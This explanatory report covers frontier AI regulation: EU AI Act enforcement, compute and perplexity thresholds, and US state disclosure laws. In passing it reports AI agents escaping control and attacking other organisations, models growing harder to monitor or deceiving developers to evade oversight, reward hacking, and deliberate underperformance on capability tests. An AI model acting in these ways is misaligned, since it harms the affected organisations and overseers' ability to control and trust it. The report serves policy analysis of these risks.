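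EU rules can affect people outside Europe, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect." A company that has to meet a strict EU rule may follow it everywhere because keeping two versions of a product costs more. Other governments may then copy the rule, partly because their own companies already obey it.

How far the EU's AI rules affect people outside Europe probably depends on the duty. If a developer tests a model for its ability to help with cyberattacks before selling it in Paris, the results are equally useful for customers in Chicago. Protecting the model's weights from theft also protects people everywhere. But a company can easily show only its European users a label saying that they are talking to a machine.

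There is little evidence yet of a Brussels effect on frontier models. The developers that follow the Code's safety chapter may be doing so worldwide, but safety frameworks were already common when they were mostly voluntary. The Commission describes the chapter as setting out "state-of-the-art practices", which suggests that leading developers also influenced the EU. The EU is also using diplomacy, not just the market, to spread its approach. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a *Financial Times* report that Brussels is seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations but has so far failed to win over President Trump.

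Companies can also keep products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. That dispute was mainly about data protection law, so it is weak evidence about the AI Act, but any developer could make the same choice. Large fines may make leaving more attractive to some. The maximum is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company that makes 2% of its sales in the EU, one maximum fine would exceed a year of those sales, but a company that makes a quarter of its sales there would lose much more by leaving for a year than by paying the fine.

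The United States may also retaliate. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Most of the leading Western developers are American, so nearly any serious fine under the AI Act would carry the same risk. When the Commission decides a case about a company's safety tests, it has to consider tariffs and perhaps other matters between the two governments.

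### The Omnibus: flexibility or retreat?

The EU amended the Act before much of it had taken effect. The Commission proposed the change, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing were due to apply on 2 August 2026, six days after the Omnibus entered into force, but will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models or the start of their enforcement.

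In the law's preamble, the Parliament and Council attribute the delay to a heavier burden than expected, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were many of the national authorities that were supposed to supervise companies. If that is right, enforcing the original date would have meant penalising companies for failing to meet requirements before anyone had explained how to meet them.

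On a favourable reading, this is how a law for a changing technology should work. The Act took over three years to pass, but legislators corrected it in eight months. They also made it stricter where a new harm had appeared. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexual images produced by its chatbot, Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

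The less favourable reading is that the EU gave way to companies. In July 2025, four months before the Commission's proposal, Andrews reported that businesses had attacked the EU's digital rules as too burdensome and that an omnibus might revise them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Commission first proposed a delay that depended on whether standards were ready. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so companies get the full delay even if the standards arrive early. Companies that spent money preparing for August 2026 also gained less from the change than those that had waited.

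The Omnibus weakened a duty already in force, replacing a requirement to ensure that staff had enough knowledge of AI with a requirement to support their learning. Its preamble refers to experience shared by "stakeholders" and to the burden on smaller companies. The claim in an independent guide to the amendments, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, that nothing already in force was rolled back is therefore slightly too generous.

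Both readings fit most of the facts, since companies can lobby for a delay that is also justified. The missing standards were a real problem. The simplest version of the pressure reading also doesn't easily explain why the EU did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to the large American developers. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and the EU postpones the rules again, the pressure reading will be much more plausible.

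The delay also points to a weakness in leaving details for later. A broad duty may be hard to enforce until someone has written the details, and legislators have limited control over when that happens. The Code for general-purpose models was two months late but still arrived in time, whereas the high-risk standards were not ready in time.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office spent the year before August 2026 holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues, discussions with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as still its first choice. If they fail, the Commission can demand information, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, fine the provider, or have the model withdrawn from the EU market.

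It first used these powers in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because journalists were already writing about the requests on the 26th and Mätzler is a lawyer who represents providers in the EU.

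The requests covered safety and copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

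The copyright requests suggest that the duties achieved little without enforcement. Publishing a summary is one of the Act's easier requirements, but a year after the duty began, dozens of companies had apparently either not published one or not answered the AI Office's questions about copyright. Some may have been within the law, because older models have until 2027 to comply.

Incident reporting has gone better. At the end of July 2026, two days before the enforcement powers began, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their models' attacks on other organisations before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies then disclosed the incidents publicly, so the Act's only effect may have been that officials found out sooner.

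The AI Office wanted more information than the companies had volunteered. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that officials had found the companies' documents insufficient. In November, Uuk reports, the Commission asked further questions, including how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

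Officials need enough expertise to judge the answers. Soares counts 145 staff at the AI Office, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance and 38 who work on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the safety staff at 36. Virkkunen put it at "over 40" in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Virkkunen added that most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

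Even if everyone on both teams worked on general-purpose models, that would be 72 people. Pour Demain, a policy organisation that wants strict enforcement, has recommended at least 160 by 2030, according to Lawfare. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

The AI Office can also draw on outside knowledge. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and the Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. It has also opened a channel for employees of AI companies to report violations in confidence, and another for businesses that build products on someone else's model. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and others complain that the most demanding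 duties depend on what companies report about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The outside experts and reporting channels may help with this problem, which more staff alone would not solve.

By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a fine or ordered any developer to change or withdraw a model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. It is too early to tell whether the threat of fines makes such incidents less likely. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks did not prevent the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face. The duty had applied for almost a year by then,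 but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Act also exempts some research, and the companies were testing their models when the attacks happened, but Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

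## Training compute as the test of which models are regulated

The EU's heaviest duties for general-purpose models depend on a compute threshold of 10^25 operations used in training. California's frontier AI law uses 10^26, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked. A compute threshold determines which developers must notify officials, test their models and explain what they found, but it does not establish whether a model is dangerous or safe.

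### Why legislators chose compute

A law on frontier models has to pick out a few models from a very large number, preferably before anyone releases them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the best measure for doing so. Developers have to plan a large training run in advance, so they can estimate its compute before they start. The company that owns the chips can check how much was used without learning trade secrets. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually get a worse model. And because compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

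Compute also tracked capability. Researchers had found "scaling laws" showing that a model's loss, or its error in predicting text, fell predictably as pre-training compute rose. Models with lower loss could generally do more. Compute was always less closely linked to danger, and Heim and Koessler call it a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's training compute from the number of chips used and the length of the training run. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of these chips for 90 to 100 days, which at full speed would be 6 or 7 × 10^25 operations. Real clusters run well below full speed. If this one averaged a third of full speed, training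 GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below the American one.

### What counts towards the total

According to Heim and Koessler, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. A developer whose training runs grew at that rate would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations about 20 months before California's threshold of 10^26. The EU's threshold is also less absolute, because the Act only presumes that a model above it poses systemic risk, whereas California's is part of the definition of a frontier model.

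The rules also differ in what they add up, as Heim and Koessler, Epoch AI and La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* describe.

| Rule | Line | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Everything meant to improve the model before release, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data |
| Biden's executive order (revoked) | 10^26 | Pre-training and post-training, but not synthetic data |
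| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Training, plus later fine-tuning and other modifications |

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward, is a form of post-training, so it seems to count under all three.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of, so measuring it seemed not worth the effort. That advice is now outdated. According to an essay Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind's policy writers, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning on its R1-Zero model as for pre-training, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 10% to 71%.

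The compute count leaves out some of the work behind a model. When a developer distils a small model from a large one, regulators typically count only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the large model's ability and used 3% as much training compute. The rules also leave out the "reward models" that grade answers during reinforcement learning, and the tools, such as web search, that make a finished model more useful.

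### Too many models above the line

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 operations in training, and two had used more than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how those numbers will grow. It projects the world's total AI compute, assumes that 30% to 40% of it will go to training released models, and divides that share among models of different sizes as developers did from 2017 to 2023.

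| Line | Models above it by the end of 2028 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

If this is right, the EU's compute threshold will no longer single out frontier models. The AI Office, which has about 70 people working on safety and compliance, would have to monitor well over a hundred models, most of them far behind the leaders.

The forecast estimates how many models will exist, but the law may not cover all of them. A Chinese model that nobody offers in Europe is outside the AI Act, and image generators may be too. Firms that modify someone else's model could push the number up. The forecast also assumes that developers keep training ever larger models, which they do not always do. Transformer reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than the model before it.

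### Too few dangerous ones

Better algorithms cause trouble in the other direction, because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. Suppose that some dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. After *t* years, the compute needed to reproduce it is

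10^26 ÷ 6^*t*.

If the compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls sixfold each year, an ability that first takes 10^26 operations will take 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, 10^25 (the EU's threshold) after about 15 months, and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. A law that set its threshold at 10^26 to catch this ability would miss nearly every later model that had it.

The pace is uncertain. If efficiency only tripled each year, the compute needed for the ability would take 25 months to fall to the EU's threshold. Small developers may also catch up more slowly than the sixfold average implies, because some improvements help mainly in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient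 at 10^25.

### Anthropic's disclosure

The first good evidence of how much training compute leading models use came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, many of them far fewer (*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家). Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, added that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that much of the recent progress had come from algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). Yet in March 2025 the company had said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger (Willison 2025).

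In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. "Most" still allows for exceptions, and another member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the line.

One such model would bring Anthropic under California's law. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the law covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must, for example, give employees a way to report dangers, and large ones must also publish a safety framework. Kaplan's figures therefore don't show that Anthropic has escaped regulation in California.

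Some duties, however, attach to the model. A large developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a new frontier model, but a Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations does not legally count as one, even if it is the most capable in the world. Anthropic publishes test results for its models anyway, so the public may notice no difference, but the company could stop doing so for models below the compute threshold.

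A firm whose models were all trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would have no obligations under California's law, however capable those models were. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a firm exists, because laboratories generally keep their compute figures secret. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would still be well above the EU's lower threshold.

Kumar and Manning suggest that thresholds could discourage companies from releasing models above them. Greater efficiency explains Anthropic's figures, and the company has asked for a stricter rule, so its case is not evidence of this effect. McCandlish says that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, and expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

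David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, opposes that line. In October he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he argued on 30 November that 10^25 is about 100 times below the leading models. Anthropic's disclosure four days later undercuts that comparison, at least for its own models, most of which are below the proposed line or less than ten times above it. His worry about smaller companies is better founded, because Kumar and Manning expect many models to be above 10^25 by 2028. How much the bill would burden those companies depends on which developers it counts as large.

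### Whether compute still works as a first filter

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute was a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misread the purpose of the thresholds. In their view, a developer whose model crosses one should have to notify officials and test the model, and the safeguards required should then depend on the test results. Catching some safe models would do little harm, because the tests would clear them.

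The reply works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter does not flag them for testing. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, but they cited estimates that post-training could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 operations would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26.

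The change could be abrupt, as it was with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built it from GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute. The score on a test of graduate-level science rose from 48% to 77%, partly because the model was allowed to think for longer before answering. Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion, so Hooker has proved closer to right about how long a fixed compute threshold would last.

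Heim and Koessler still have a strong point about timing. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so officials who want notice of a large training run before it begins need a measure they can know in advance, such as planned compute. Epoch AI, despite its criticism of compute thresholds, also thinks compute can help identify which models deserve scrutiny. Compute is a reasonable trigger for early notice, but once people can test a model, low training compute is a poor reason to leave it unregulated.

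### Moving the line

The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold without a new statute, but it is not obvious which it should do. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it, such as evidence that the models it covers are fairly harmless, or a growing burden on developers with little money. To keep up with a sixfold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, the Commission would have to cut the threshold from 10^25 to about 2.8 × 10^23 within two years, and the rules would then cover many small developers.

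Regulators could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that rules covering every model within a factor of ten of that run's compute would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number if it knew how much compute the largest run used.

A threshold set at a fraction of the largest training run rises as that run grows. Suppose an ability first required 10^26 operations, the largest run at the time, and the threshold was a tenth of that, or 10^25. If the largest run grows fourfold a year and efficiency improves sixfold, developers could train a model with the same ability below the threshold after about nine months, sooner than if the threshold had stayed at 10^25. This is acceptable if the main danger lies in abilities nobody has seen before. But if officials fear a particular ability,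 such as help with making a biological weapon, a relative threshold is the wrong choice, because the rules would stop covering models with that ability just as more people became able to build them.

### Measuring what a model can do

Legislators could instead regulate models by their results on tests. Test results are closer to what legislators care about, and it doesn't matter how a developer achieved them. But they are available only after training, and Leicht warned that a developer might make its model underperform.

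Any capability score is also imprecise. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a margin of error from about 151.5 to 158.4. If a law set its threshold at 155, the company could cite this estimate in court to argue that the model fell below it, and the regulator could cite the same estimate to argue the opposite. A capability test is therefore more useful as a second test, for models that a compute threshold misses, than as the only one.

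### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pre-training. This measure lies between compute and capability. Developers would not go past a limit until they could better understand and monitor AI, for example by finding a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

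To calculate perplexity, researchers give the model text it has not seen in training. At each step they record the probability *p* that it gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. Over *N* tokens,

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*, and perplexity = e^loss.

OpenAI measured the loss, also called log-perplexity, of its models on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, meaning it was as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A later model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, or 2.1 equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named no initial limit or date.

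Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute as a regulatory threshold. If a developer finds a way to reach a loss of 0.76 with a sixth of the operations, the model may fall below a compute threshold, but its perplexity will be the same.

It does not capture what happens after pre-training, as Pachocki acknowledges. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own losses, but argued that this weakness was serious. IT之家 reports his comparison of OpenAI's models, which used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

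| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on this measure.

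Developers could also game a limit on pre-training perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that an extremely capable model could surely do without the letter Z. A developer could therefore train a model to predict that letter very badly, which would worsen its score without making it much less useful. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, though weaker than other ways of slowing development. Scores are also hard to compare between laboratories, because each uses its own test data.

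Kaplan also warned that a limit on pre-training alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. When the rewards in that training are badly designed, models can learn to raise their score without doing the task, so the limit might make models less trustworthy. He would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and independent auditors working inside the company. He would also have developers wait before using a new model to build its successor.

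### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan have proposed "entity-based" regulation, which would apply to a company based on its size or its spending on AI research, regardless of how much compute any one model used. The rules would cover the company's security and internal use of its models as well as its products. Epoch AI mentions rules for whole organisations as a way to avoid disputes about which kinds of compute count. More efficient training would also matter less, because a company that saves compute on one model will probably use it on the next.

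Money is still only a proxy for danger. A retailer might spend heavily on software that recommends products, while a small team could distil a dangerous model cheaply. Revenue is a worse guide than research spending, because investors can fund a laboratory for years before it sells anything.

California already considers both training compute and revenue. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A rich company with very efficient models can therefore stay outside the law, and a laboratory with one enormous model but little revenue avoids the heaviest duties. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists which companies to cover among the decisions California faces as it puts the law into practice. If meeting either condition were enough, both of these developers would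 owe the full duties, but so would every large company in the state that has never trained a model. Counting spending on AI research instead of revenue would avoid that problem.

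## California, New York and Illinois: required disclosure and audits

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. Legislators chose this approach after the governor vetoed a more demanding bill. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Officials in these three states do not decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

### SB 1047 and the veto

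Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a way to shut down their models, and it would have clarified their liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe.

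The developer would first have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable, and if the state sued, a court would have had to decide. The argument for this was that the firm that knows most about a danger should answer for it. But there was no agreed way to measure the danger, so a cautious firm might hold back a harmless model while a bold one argued that its risks were reasonable. Several of the largest developers, including OpenAI, opposed the bill. Critics also objected that efficient smaller models can escape a compute threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

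Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that developers needed safety protocols and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could hold back useful innovation. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by training compute and is open to the same objection. The burden on developers therefore probably mattered more to him than which models the bill covered.

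### "Trust but verify"

Newsom asked three experts, from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, to lead a study of what California should do instead. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any particular bill. It found that developers withheld a great deal of information, and it recommended policies that would produce evidence for later decisions.

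The report called its approach "trust but verify". Developers would use their own expertise to manage risks and publish what they did. Outside evaluators, whistleblowers and a system for reporting accidents would help others check them. The report also proposed "safe harbours", which protect outside researchers from legal action when they test a model in good faith.

Wiener rewrote SB 53 around these ideas in July 2025, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The final law has no safe harbours. A California Assembly committee analysis shows that late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

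### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

The law is mainly about catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

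A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it approaches ten matters. These include how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of internal use. The statute lets the developer choose its own approach to each matter, but the developer must comply with what it has written. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

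Every covered developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

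Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers have little guidance on what such reports should contain. It suggests covering the model's capabilities and safeguards, how the company uses the model, and how it governs that use.

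Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under the law's narrow definition, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

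SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. A developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must offer an anonymous channel for such reports and give the employee monthly updates. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

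However, the whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking. This is a serious gap, because a company can do something dangerous without breaking any law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to the bill for narrowing who qualifies for protection.

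A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report required information, makes a materially false statement or fails to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The EU could fine the same company €15 million. If the company saved $5 million by skipping a test it had promised to run, it would still be $4 million ahead after paying California's penalty. The penalty would deter it only if the attorney general could show several violations, or if the company feared the publicity more than the fine.

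### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The act requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

Illinois passed its law in July 2026. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) describes duties much like California's, plus a yearly audit by an independent third party. Developers must publish a summary of each audit, with sensitive details removed, and share the findings with the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), a ban on false statements begins in January 2027, but most other duties begin a year later.

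| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit every year | No | No | Yes |

Together the three states have about a fifth of the US population but roughly 40% of its AI market, according to a lawmakers' estimate reported in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). A developer is unlikely to give up that much business to avoid publishing a safety framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of consensus on such frameworks, including similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, even though the federal government opposes state regulation.

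### Holding firms to their own promises

These laws let a state regulate a technology it does not fully understand. Suppose a company promises to have outsiders test every new model for its ability to help make a biological weapon. The attorney general does not have to know whether that is the best test. If the company releases a model without the test, it has broken its framework. If it says the test was done when it was not, it has also made a false statement. Companies can adopt better tests as the science improves, without waiting for legislators.

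The first public dispute came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI had rated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, a "high" cybersecurity risk, its first model to get that rating. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without them.

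OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act independently for long periods, and its tests suggested this one could not. But it admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating and has not announced a case about the release.

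The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published both its framework and its rating of the model. OpenAI had also written the rule it was accused of breaking, and explained what the rule meant only when it released the model. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking a framework, so a company that sincerely misread its own framework could still be penalized. A company can avoid this problem by writing a vaguer framework. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

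Companies often weaken their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and found 306 existing commitments that had changed materially. In 75% of these cases, the company had weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For example, one of Google DeepMind's danger thresholds had referred to AI research speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The company said it had "sharpened" its definitions in the new version, but that version compares the speed-up only with "historical rates", which makes it harder to tell when a model has crossed the threshold.

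Zhu also checked whether the companies' own accounts of their revisions disclosed the changes. On a strict test, which required an account to identify both the commitment and the direction of the change, the accounts missed 64% of material changes. On a looser test, which required only naming the general kind of commitment, they missed 30%. On the strict test, they missed 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. The 30% figure is more reliable, because AI models did most of the initial classification and all of the independent checks, and they often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part.

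SB 53's duty to justify changes did not produce an obvious improvement. The strict figure was 60% for revisions before the law took effect and 67% for those after. But this compares three revisions with five, from a different mix of companies, so it is weak evidence of the law's effect.

xAI's record raises a more direct question. Zhu found 44 material changes between its frameworks of December 2025 and June 2026, 24 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment, and no published account of the revision at all. SB 53 requires large developers to justify material modifications, but it does not define the term, and Zhu's definition may not be the one a court would use. The finding does not prove that xAI broke the law, though it is a good reason for the attorney general to ask.

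Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old version would also work. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. Requiring either would improve the law and take companies little work, because a company that has just rewritten its framework already has both versions.

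### What an audit can check

An auditor could catch a company breaking promises that outsiders cannot check. The auditor turns each promise into questions with definite answers, such as whether the company ran a certain test before release and who approved the result. The auditor can then answer most of these questions from company records and interviews with staff.

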